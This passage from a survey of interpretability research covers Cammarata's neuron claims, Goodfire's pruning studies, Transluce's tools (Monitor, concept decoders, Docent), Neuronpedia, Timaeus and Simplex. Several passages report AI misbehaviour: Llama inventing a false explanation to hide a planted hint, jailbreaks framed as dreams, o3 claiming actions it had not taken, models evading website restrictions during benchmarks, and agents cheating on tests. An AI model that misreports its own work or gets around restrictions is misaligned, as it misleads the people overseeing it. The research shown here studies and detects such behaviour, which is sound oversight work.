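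Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of a language model's neurons have one main job comes from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Another 7% have two related jobs, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand 2–4%. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons. The models and tools have both changed since then, so the difference between these figures doesn't show how much clearer neurons have become.

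Cammarata attributes most of the remaining confusion to a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with a simple role that then broadens. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only in its final state might think its responses had nothing in common.

The percentages also depend on what counts as one job for a neuron. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers have to decide whether to count those responses. Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis and the neuron counts preliminary.

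### The pruning test and its limits

In November, Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. The researchers set the most weakly activated 92.2% of neurons in the selected experts to zero. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%, which suggests that most of the useful computation for any one token happens in a small share of the neurons.

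They then had AI agents write descriptions of individual neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text usually has little to do with the description. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. The descriptions also helped the agents write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons with several unrelated functions.

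In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a small group called inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open-weight models. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9%. In all four families of models that don't use a mixture of experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed far more of them.

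| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also questioned the figure for Goodfire's model, because Goodfire had left untouched the one expert in each layer that is always active. When inneratom-ai included these experts' neurons in the count, Goodfire's procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, which is still sparse. But a person could not read an explanation that involves more than 100,000 neurons for each token, even if every neuron had a clear label.

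Anthropic's programme for visiting researchers produced related evidence on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

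Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, and the researchers usually had to change many of them to make the model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. These findings support Cammarata's view that neurons are readable, but they also show why a label for one neuron explains only a small part of an answer.

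### What the critics dispute

Several prominent researchers thought Cammarata had claimed too much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports three of their responses. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and he thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall state of the field.

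Potts isn't an opponent of interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organized, Potts had written that the field's success stories were increasing fast. Potts and Nanda had both commented on a draft of McGrath's essay on intentional design.

The November studies tested related claims with measurements, which partly answers the charge that Cammarata had only a hunch. They are a weaker answer to Hilton's criticism. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, and both could be roughly right. A researcher might know the main function of nearly every neuron without knowing how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce a plan or a lie. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

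Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, and expects superposition in the list of activations that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons within each layer. The list needs more compression because it has to carry information for many later parts of the network. Superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. Linsefors also points out that Goodfire's latest form of parameter decomposition found fewer active parts in these layers than there were neurons.

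Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, has a similar view and expects researchers to need several tools, according to *Thinking in Silico*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Neurons may already be clear enough to study directly, while the activations between layers and the attention layers each need their own method. If so, Cammarata's work would remove one use for SAEs but leave others.

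### Ambitious and pragmatic aims

Goodfire was optimistic about interpretability well before the neuron debate. In 2025, Ho explained why in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. Researchers had repeatedly found orderly structures inside models, such as numbers arranged along a spiral that a model uses for addition. They can also measure and change every part of a network, which biologists can't do with a living brain. Ho expected AI agents to take over much of the tedious work, and thought the field had made good progress for its size, which Ho guessed was fewer than 150 full-time researchers. Ho also said that success wasn't guaranteed.

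Later work has supported some parts of this case more than others. The agents that described neurons for Tigges and colleagues did the kind of work Ho had predicted. But Ho had also relied on SAEs, and in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* discussed breakthrough results in using them to resolve superposition. Cammarata now argues that the problem of superposition was largely a misunderstanding.

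Google DeepMind's interpretability team had meanwhile become less ambitious. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that he no longer expected researchers to reverse-engineer AI models completely. In December, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to do so to what it called pragmatic interpretability. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems that researchers can test on today's models. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presented the change as a way to have more impact on safety.

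Under the team's rules, researchers should first try simple tools, such as prompting a model, reading its written reasoning, or using probes and steering, and develop new methods only when these fail. Curiosity-driven research is still welcome, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends a time limit and a proxy task to check whether the findings are useful. Leo Gao replied by defending the ambitious aim of understanding networks fully from the bottom up. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both sides are partly right, and agrees with the pragmatic side that research needs to be grounded in real behaviour and data.

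Goodfire works on both sides of this divide. *Features as Rewards* mostly follows DeepMind's rules, since it applies probes to a specific problem and compares them with simply asking the model. The neuron research is closer to the older ambition, and it mainly tests how well people or AI agents can describe neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) suggested the more demanding test of whether an explanation predicts a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The proposed cases include nonsense text, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Models are most likely to surprise their developers on such unusual inputs, and descriptions based on ordinary text may not apply there.

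## Transluce: a nonprofit that builds public tools for examining AI models

Transluce is a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco that builds public tools for examining AI models. Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann launched it in October 2024. Its first tools let anyone look up what individual neurons in a language model respond to. By 2026 it had shifted much of its work to studying how models behave.

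### The case for public tools

Steinhardt, the chief executive, leads an AI safety research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The SCAI conference biography *Jacob Steinhardt* also lists a period as a research scientist at OpenAI. Schwettmann, the chief scientist, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had worked on interpretability agents, AI systems that run experiments on other models to learn how they work.

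Transluce's founders argued in their launch letter that tools for judging AI have to be scalable and open. A large model has too many neurons and possible behaviours for people to study by hand, so AI systems should do most of the analysis and explain what they find. The tools should be open because AI companies have a commercial interest in finding their own models safe. If the tools are public, outsiders can check them and use them to reach their own conclusions.

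The founders planned to release their tools first and use them on open-weight models, where anyone could repeat the analysis and point out mistakes. Transluce would take the tools to frontier labs and governments only after that, so that private assessments would meet the same standard as public ones. Apollo, by contrast, had planned from the start to become an auditor for the labs.

One reader objected that developers will train their models to do well on any public test. An evaluator who keeps a test private and runs it as a service at least knows how many times a lab has tried to pass it. The objection applies more to a fixed set of questions than to a general tool for examining models, but a developer could also train a model until a public tool no longer revealed problems.

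### A description for every neuron

A list of a model's most active neurons is of little use to someone who doesn't know what they respond to. Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 neurons. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, published descriptions of all of them. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect examples. The researchers ran Llama on a large collection of chatbot conversations and web pages, and kept the passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Llama's neurons can also have negative activations, so they collected those separately. One neuron, for example, had positive activations for the US east coast and negative ones for the Pacific Northwest.
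2. Propose descriptions. They showed between 10 and 20 of these passages to another language model, with the most strongly activating words highlighted, and asked it to describe the pattern. They did this 25 times for each neuron, varying the passages to get different answers.
3. Score the descriptions. A third model, called the simulator, read a description and some new passages and predicted how active the neuron would be on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.
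4. Keep the description with the highest score.

Before describing the whole model, Transluce tried this method on 2,000 neurons and trained the describing model on the winning descriptions, which improved its later suggestions.

This invented example shows how the scoring works. The first row gives a neuron's activations for the sentence "Payment is due Friday". The other rows give the activations the simulator predicts from two candidate descriptions.

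| | Payment | is | due | Friday | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 | 0.99 |
| Predicted from "money" | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −0.22 |

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means there is no such relationship. "Deadlines" is therefore the better description. Scores for candidate descriptions of a real neuron can differ just as much. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a description listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

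Choi and colleagues compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, a co-author who had scored best of four people in a trial. The expert described 100 randomly chosen neurons and could revise each description after seeing its score. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The comparison gave the automatic method two advantages. It had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three, and the simulator had been trained on descriptions much like the ones it was scoring. When the researchers used a larger Llama model without this training as the simulator, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, and the automatic descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. It is safer to conclude that the two were about equally good.

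The full set of descriptions cost about $21,000, or less than 5 cents per neuron. The expert spent 3.6 minutes on each neuron. At that rate, one person would need about 14 years of full-time work to describe the whole model, even without describing positive and negative activations separately.

The descriptions cover only the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, but a neuron may also affect an answer when it is less active. Choi and colleagues also point out that the descriptions show what a neuron responds to but not how the model uses it.

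Transluce chose to describe neurons when many researchers preferred SAE features. Choi and colleagues found neurons useful enough without the extra step of training an SAE. But they saw some confusing cases, such as "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and suggested superposition as a possible cause. Two years later, Cammarata argued much more strongly that neurons were readable.

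### Monitor and the 9.11 mistake

Transluce used the descriptions in Monitor, a public website for examining Llama's answers. A user asks Llama a question, and Monitor finds neurons that were important for the answer. Because thousands of descriptions are too many to read, a language model sorts through them and groups related neurons. The user can then strengthen a group or switch it off and see whether the answer changes.

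Transluce demonstrated Monitor on a well-known mistake: when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 was larger, Llama often chose 9.11. Monitor showed that neurons related to dates were active, which suggested that Llama was treating the numbers as dates, since 11 September comes after 8 September. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a later Transluce paper, reports that suppressing these neurons corrected the error.

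A user reported a similar success in a comment on Transluce's launch letter. Llama had answered that "berry" contains no letter "r". Monitor found groups of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the user switched those neurons off, Llama correctly counted two.

These experiments show that the neurons affected the answers, which a description alone can't show. They are weaker evidence that the explanations are correct. The first question has only two possible answers, so any change that makes Llama less sure of the wrong one may produce the right one. Someone who tries several groups of neurons may also stop at the first group that works and has a plausible explanation. A stronger test would switch off unrelated groups of the same size and check many similar questions.

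A developer also wouldn't want to leave the date neurons off, because the model needs them for questions about dates. Monitor is more useful for finding a possible cause, which the developer can try to fix in training. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that Monitor's automatic grouping sometimes missed informative clusters.

### Training a model to explain activations

Users of Monitor still have to work out what a group of active neurons means. In December 2025, Huang and colleagues introduced predictive concept decoders (PCDs), which answer questions about a model's activations in ordinary language. A PCD's encoder turns the activations into a short list of concepts, and its decoder, a modified copy of the model under study, uses the list to answer a question.

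The encoder computes

a′ = W₂ TopK(W₁a + b),

where a is the list of activations for one token. W₁ measures how strongly each concept in a dictionary is present, with b as an adjustment. TopK keeps the largest k values and sets the rest to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into activations that the decoder can read. Huang and colleagues studied a layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has 4,096 activations per token. Their dictionary had 32,768 concepts, of which the encoder kept 16.

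In the two-neuron example, the French contract has activations of (5, 4), which score 5 along the French direction, 6.2 along law and −1.6 along cookery. With k = 2, the encoder would pass on French and law, but with k = 1 it would pass on only law, and the decoder could no longer determine the contract's language. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to learn which concepts are likely to be useful in general.

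Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers cut passages from web pages into three parts of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two parts, the encoder summarizes Llama's activations for the second, and the decoder predicts the third from that summary. This stage needs no labels because the page contains the answer. In the second stage, the decoder learns to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user, such as whether the user is married.

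Huang and colleagues then tested whether the decoder could reveal things that Llama didn't report. In one test, they asked Llama for a large prime number and secretly gave it the answer as a hint. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a mathematical trick, but the decoder often revealed the hint. In another test, they used three kinds of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. When the jailbreak presented the request as part of a dream, the decoder recognized the harmful request 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, recognized it less than 30% of the time.

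Relying on the short list of concepts sometimes made the decoder less accurate. For the most complicated jailbreak, removing the encoder and giving the decoder all the activations more than tripled its success rate. This version was also the best at revealing the secret hint. But without the list, a person can't check which concepts led to the decoder's answer. The loss in accuracy from using the list became smaller with more training.

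Standard SAEs also remain competitive. The encoder's concepts were easier to interpret than SAE features when there was little training data, but they stopped improving after roughly 100 million tokens, and SAEs with 50 active features overtook them. SAEs trained with the end-to-end goal that Apollo's team had proposed levelled off too, so the problem may come from judging a dictionary by its effect on predicted text. When the researchers steered Llama by adding a concept to its activations, SAE features identified that concept more reliably than the encoder's concepts did.

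Huang and colleagues also returned to the mistake about decimals. They asked the decoder what Llama was thinking about besides numbers, and about 30% of its answers mentioned times and dates. Concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. These results agree with the one from Monitor, and the agreement is useful evidence because the researchers had found the date neurons by a different method.

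Llama's stated reason for refusing harmful requests is usually to protect the user, but the decoder's output mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts included legal contexts. The same description also included full stops and references to future events, so the concept could have been active for many other reasons. The result gives researchers a hypothesis to test but doesn't establish why Llama refuses.

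### Finding behaviour that developers miss

One of Transluce's three launch tools used an AI agent to search for prompts that would produce a behaviour the user described. The agent needed only a model's replies, not access to its internals, so it could also test closed models such as GPT-4o.

Transluce later trained such agents by reinforcement learning. Some harmful behaviours are so rare that an agent trying random prompts gets almost no reward. Transluce's PRBO method handles this by estimating a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's answers match a written description, as explained in 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*. The agent can then improve its prompts before it finds a clear example. With this method, Transluce found that some open-weight models would recommend self-harm to users. In separate tests before OpenAI released o3, Transluce found that the model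 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken.

Transluce's most widely used tool, Docent, helps people analyse transcripts, the text records of what AI agents wrote and did during a task. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. When a user asks Docent to look for something, such as cheating or a broken test, a language model reads the transcripts and points to relevant passages.

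In an early example, Transluce used Docent to discover that GPT-4o was failing some tasks in InterCode, a test of hacking and programming skills, because software the model tried to use was missing. When Transluce installed the software, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. Evaluators use such tests to judge whether a model could help with cyberattacks, and a broken test can make a model look less capable than it is.

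Docent also helped explain why one OpenAI model scored lower than its predecessor on Terminal-Bench, a test of complex computer tasks. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of attempts, compared with 29% for the older one, and the instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher. This shows that the original scores partly measured speed, but not which model would score higher without a time limit, because the comparison leaves out the longest tasks.

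Other researchers have used Docent too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares AI agents, used it to analyse 2,184 transcripts and check, for example, whether agents succeeded more often when they verified their own work. *Transect* (2026), which introduces another transcript tool, calls Docent prominent but describes it mainly as a way to explore transcripts interactively. Its own tool instead runs a fixed analysis on many transcripts and shows the results on a timeline.

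Users who rely on a language model to read transcripts may not notice its mistakes. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes an attempt to address this. Before an analysis starts, the user can see which transcripts it will include and exactly what the language model will look for. The model must then cite the passages behind its conclusions. Transluce used this method to look for cheating in 200 successful attempts at SWE-rebench, a programming test, and found some within about 15 minutes. The citations make it easier to reject a false accusation, but they don't help the user find cheating that the model missed.

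### Donations and paid work

Transluce has relied mostly on donations. Siviq, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists $6.87 million in contributions between late May and the end of 2024. Transluce spent about $1.7 million in that period and had seven employees. Unlike Apollo in its first year, it ended the period with several times as much money as it had spent.

Transluce's *Our Purpose* lists Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures among its supporters. Schmidt Sciences also funds FAR.AI. The tax return lists Mike McCormick as a Transluce director, and MATS's *Mike McCormick* identifies him as Halcyon's chief executive.

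Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the organization's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing. The policy forbids funding that gives a donor editorial control, but Transluce may still have to criticize the companies that employ these donors.

Around the end of 2025, Transluce sought $11 million for the following year, including $2 million through Manifund, the website Apollo had used. It planned to spend 60% on expanding its existing research, including hiring engineers and getting ten times as much computing power. Another 15% would go to evaluating new models and urgent risks, including those to mental health and child safety. The rest would go to governance, new research areas and overheads.

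By then, Transluce was earning about 20% of its funding, after reporting no earned income for 2024. It had a contract with the European Union's AI Office and said that more than 25 organizations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo, had used Docent. It wanted to turn this income into a sustainable business and use donations to pay for work in the public interest. Transluce states in its independence policy that it has not been paid for any of its evaluations so far.

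### How much of the work is still interpretability?

Transluce's descriptions of itself reflect the change in its work. In 2024, it said it wanted to build technology for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. By 2026, it said in a job advertisement for an *AI Behavior Engineer* that it was building public technology for "scalable AI evaluation and oversight". The engineer would measure models' behaviour and work with experts in other fields.

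Transluce has advertised for researchers who know about mental health, child safety or related social sciences and can also help design evaluations. It needs such experts because deciding how a chatbot should answer a distressed teenager is much harder than checking whether a program works, which a researcher can do by running it. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a speaker from Transluce said that people find it hard to agree even on what counts as sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily.

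Transluce's list of publications had 29 entries in November 2026. Ten were about evaluations and five about incidents involving AI agents on the public internet. In October, for example, a volunteer reported that models from several companies had tried to get around website restrictions while taking benchmark tests. Transluce also investigated agents that had targeted US and Canadian government websites.

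Another 11 entries were about training models for oversight, which is where Transluce's interpretability work continues. Transluce wants to train specialized models that can test other models and answer questions about their behaviour. A concept decoder does this by reading activations, but other models in the programme may read only text or training data. Interpretability no longer has its own heading on the list, but Transluce hasn't abandoned it, whereas Apollo apparently did. The projects Transluce has offered to newcomers in MATS include interpretability tools and better language models for judging transcripts in Docent.

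Access probably explains part of the shift. Outside researchers usually can't see the activations of closed models, but Transluce can test any public chatbot by talking to it. Behavioural tests are also a quicker way to answer the questions governments and the public are asking. The founders originally hoped to combine the two approaches, for instance by searching for cases where deception-related features were active but the output showed no sign of deception. The secret-hint test came close to this, but it used a small model and a secret the researchers had planted.

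Transluce now has a chance to work inside a frontier lab, as its founders had planned. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, says Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI. They will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and will publish their conclusions. Goodfire will study the models' internals in the same programme.

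## Smaller groups: Neuronpedia, Timaeus, Simplex, Leap Laboratories and Guide Labs

Five smaller groups were founded in 2023 and 2024, each around one main idea. Neuronpedia is a public website where researchers look up the features and neurons of language models. Timaeus studies how structure forms in a network during training, and Simplex has a mathematical theory of what networks represent. The other two, Leap Laboratories and Guide Labs, are startups. Leap Laboratories set out to explain any kind of AI model and later turned to scientific data. Guide Labs trains language models that are meant to be interpretable from the start.

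### Neuronpedia's shared database

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023. It began as a reference work for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using data from OpenAI and Neel Nanda. Lin also turned it into a game in which players wrote explanations of neurons for a language model to score. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

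The game helped with only one narrow research question, so Lin closed it in early 2024 and made the site a tool for researchers. Joseph Bloom, who had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on GPT-2 small, suggested the new direction. Lin reported that Bloom's SAEs alone gave the site about 295,000 feature pages. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges then worked together as Decode Research, the organization that builds and runs Neuronpedia.

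Labelling the features of a newly trained SAE takes a lot of time and computing power. Neuronpedia labels each feature once and keeps the labels available to everyone.

Someone looking for a model's legal features can search the labels, or paste in a contract and see which features become active. Each feature has a dashboard showing the passages that activate it most, how often it is active and which words it makes the model more likely to write next. Researchers can test a feature's label on new sentences, then steer the model with the feature and see how the answers change. A program can do the same for thousands of features at once. Another tool draws a graph of how features influence one another while the model answers a particular prompt.

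When Lin released Neuronpedia's code in March 2025, the site's database covered 11 models and more than 60 million features and similar units. By October 2026, the site listed about 40 models. It hosts SAEs and other data from organizations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba, Goodfire and Apollo. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method for translating activations into text, and the company released an interactive version of the method through Neuronpedia.

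The site isn't tied to SAEs either. It hosts AxBench, a Stanford project in which simple methods steered models better than SAEs did. In November 2026, a month after Cammarata's essay on readable neurons, Neuronpedia returned to neurons, the subject it started with, on a much larger scale. It announced in *The Residual Stream* data on 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community.

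The site is free to use, and donors fund it. Decode Research has a fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, according to Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). Its first donors found it through Manifund, and its later supporters include the Long-Term Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and Anthropic.

Decode spends much of the money on computing. After Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, Decode planned to make 40 million dashboards for it. According to Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, about a fifth were ready when Decode applied for a grant to make more. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope, suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. Charitable money therefore helped display a large company's data, though the company had released it for anyone to use.

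Decode also depends on very few people. One of its funders was worried when Tigges, its main member with a research background, decided to leave. The funder was glad that David Chanin, who had studied the faults of SAEs, wanted to take part, and paid the full amount Chanin requested (Manifund, *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*).

### Timaeus and the local learning coefficient

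Timaeus set out to study how and when structure forms in models during training, whereas Neuronpedia's data mostly come from models that have finished training. Stan van Wingerden, Jesse Hoogland and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel launched Timaeus on 22 October 2023 with the post *Announcing Timaeus* (2023). Its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who later gave up a tenured post to lead the work.

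Timaeus started with $142,000 from Manifund. Evan Hubinger, who had also helped fund Apollo, was one of the main donors. Like Decode, Timaeus used Ashgro as its fiscal sponsor. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants totaling $1,557,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*.

The founders called their approach developmental interpretability. They suspected that many important structures in a network form during phase transitions, relatively sudden changes that resemble water freezing. If researchers could detect these transitions, they might notice a dangerous ability or value as it formed and intervene before training ended.

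Timaeus's main tool comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe. You can usually change a neural network's weights in many ways without changing what the network does. In this theory, the more freedom there is to do so, the simpler the network is, however many weights it has. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) turned this idea into a number that researchers can estimate for a real network.

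Imagine a landscape in which every point is a possible set of weights and the height is the network's prediction error. Training ends at the bottom of a valley. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby points that are less than ε above the bottom. When ε is small, and leaving aside a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the local learning coefficient. Lau and colleagues compare two valleys in a landscape with only two weights. In the first, the height is w₁² + w₂² and λ is 1, so halving ε also halves the area. In the second, the height is w₁²w₂⁴ and λ is 1/4, so halving ε still leaves 84% of the area. The second valley has much more room near the bottom, which makes it the simpler solution.

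No one can measure such volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. The researchers estimate λ by moving the weights slightly and seeing how much the error rises:

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average error near w* − error at w*)

Here w* is the trained weights, n is the number of training examples and log is the natural logarithm. To find the average, a program starts at w* and takes many small steps. Each step combines a push towards lower error, a pull back towards w* and some random noise.

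Suppose a network has 10,000 training examples and an error of 0.500. The factor n / log n, where n is the number of examples, is about 1,086. If the average error at nearby weights is 0.510, the estimate is 1,086 × 0.010 = 10.9. If the average is only 0.502, the estimate is 2.2, and the network is simpler because small changes to its weights raise its error less.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the correct value is known from theory, and found it accurate. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the coefficient and raised accuracy on new images. Training error fell to almost zero in most cases, so it couldn't have revealed these differences.

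The coefficient also helps to explain why a phase transition might happen. In the Bayesian form of the theory, learning favours the solution with the lowest value of

n × error + λ × log n.

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards simplicity. The invented example below compares a simple solution with one that is more accurate but more complex.

| Training examples | Simple solution (error 0.50, λ = 10) | Complex solution (error 0.49, λ = 30) |
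|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,092 | 5,176 |
| 100,000 | 50,115 | 49,345 |

The simple solution is preferred with 10,000 examples and the complex one with 100,000. The switch happens at about 20,000, when the complex solution's extra accuracy begins to outweigh its extra complexity.

In ordinary training, by contrast, the weights change over time while the dataset usually stays the same. Timaeus had evidence linking the two kinds of transition in toy models, but not yet in realistic ones. A reader of the launch post pointed out that people often call any S-shaped error curve a phase transition, which is a much weaker claim. The post already included the strongest criticism Timaeus knew of, which was that no one could say how common phase transitions are or whether they make a good target for alignment research.

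The estimate also depends on practical choices, such as how strongly the sampling steps are pulled towards w*. According to *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which used the coefficient to follow small networks as they learned to sort, the pull has to be weak enough for the steps to cover the whole valley but strong enough to keep them out of neighbouring ones. Sampling can also take many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposed a related measure that needs only a few samples and works on networks far from the bottom of a valley.

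In a summary of Timaeus's work in 2024, Murfet listed papers that verified key predictions of the theory and reported that the main techniques now worked on much larger models, with billions of parameters. This removed the group's main worry, that the mathematics would never be practical. In June 2026, Clark (2026) reported in the newsletter *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK's AI Security Institute were forming a nonprofit called Sequent, which was soon renamed Resolution.

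### Simplex and beliefs about a hidden process

Gietelink Oldenziel also co-wrote the first major paper from Simplex, which Paul Riechers and Adam Shai founded in 2024. Riechers had a doctorate in theoretical physics, and Shai had spent over a decade in neuroscience, most recently at Stanford. Simplex relies on grants. While trying to build a team, Shai reported early commitments of $30,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By August 2025, Simplex had a grant from Astera, a funder of scientific research, according to *Understanding intelligence*, an interview with the founders (Mahalingam, 2025).

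A language model learns only to predict the next token. Riechers and Shai wanted to work out mathematically what it has to represent to do this well. They used computational mechanics, a theory first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. According to this theory, a good predictor has to keep track of its beliefs about the hidden state of whatever produces the data, meaning a list of probabilities, one for each possible state.

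*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a machine that writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. The machine has three hidden states, each named after what it will write next. An observer who sees only the digits and starts reading at an unknown point has to infer the state. The table shows how the observer's probabilities for the three states change.

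| Digits seen so far | Zero state | One state | Random state | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

In the second row, the first 0 could have come from the zero state, which always writes 0, or from the random state, which writes 0 half the time. The zero state is therefore twice as likely to have written it. The machine moves from the zero state to the one state, so the one state now has a probability of 2/3.

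In general, if η is the current belief and the next token is x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the machine will write x and move from one given state to another. The symbol 1 stands for a column of ones, so the division simply makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The third and fifth rows show why beliefs contain more than the next prediction. After both "0, 1" and "1, 0", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But only after "0, 1" does the observer know that the digit after next will be 0. A network that stored only its next prediction couldn't distinguish these two cases.

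With three states, each belief is also a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on a different three-state process called Mess3. The possible beliefs about Mess3 form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers then used linear regression, which works much like a linear probe, to look for these beliefs in the network's 64 activations per token. They found a plane in which the activations formed almost the same fractal.

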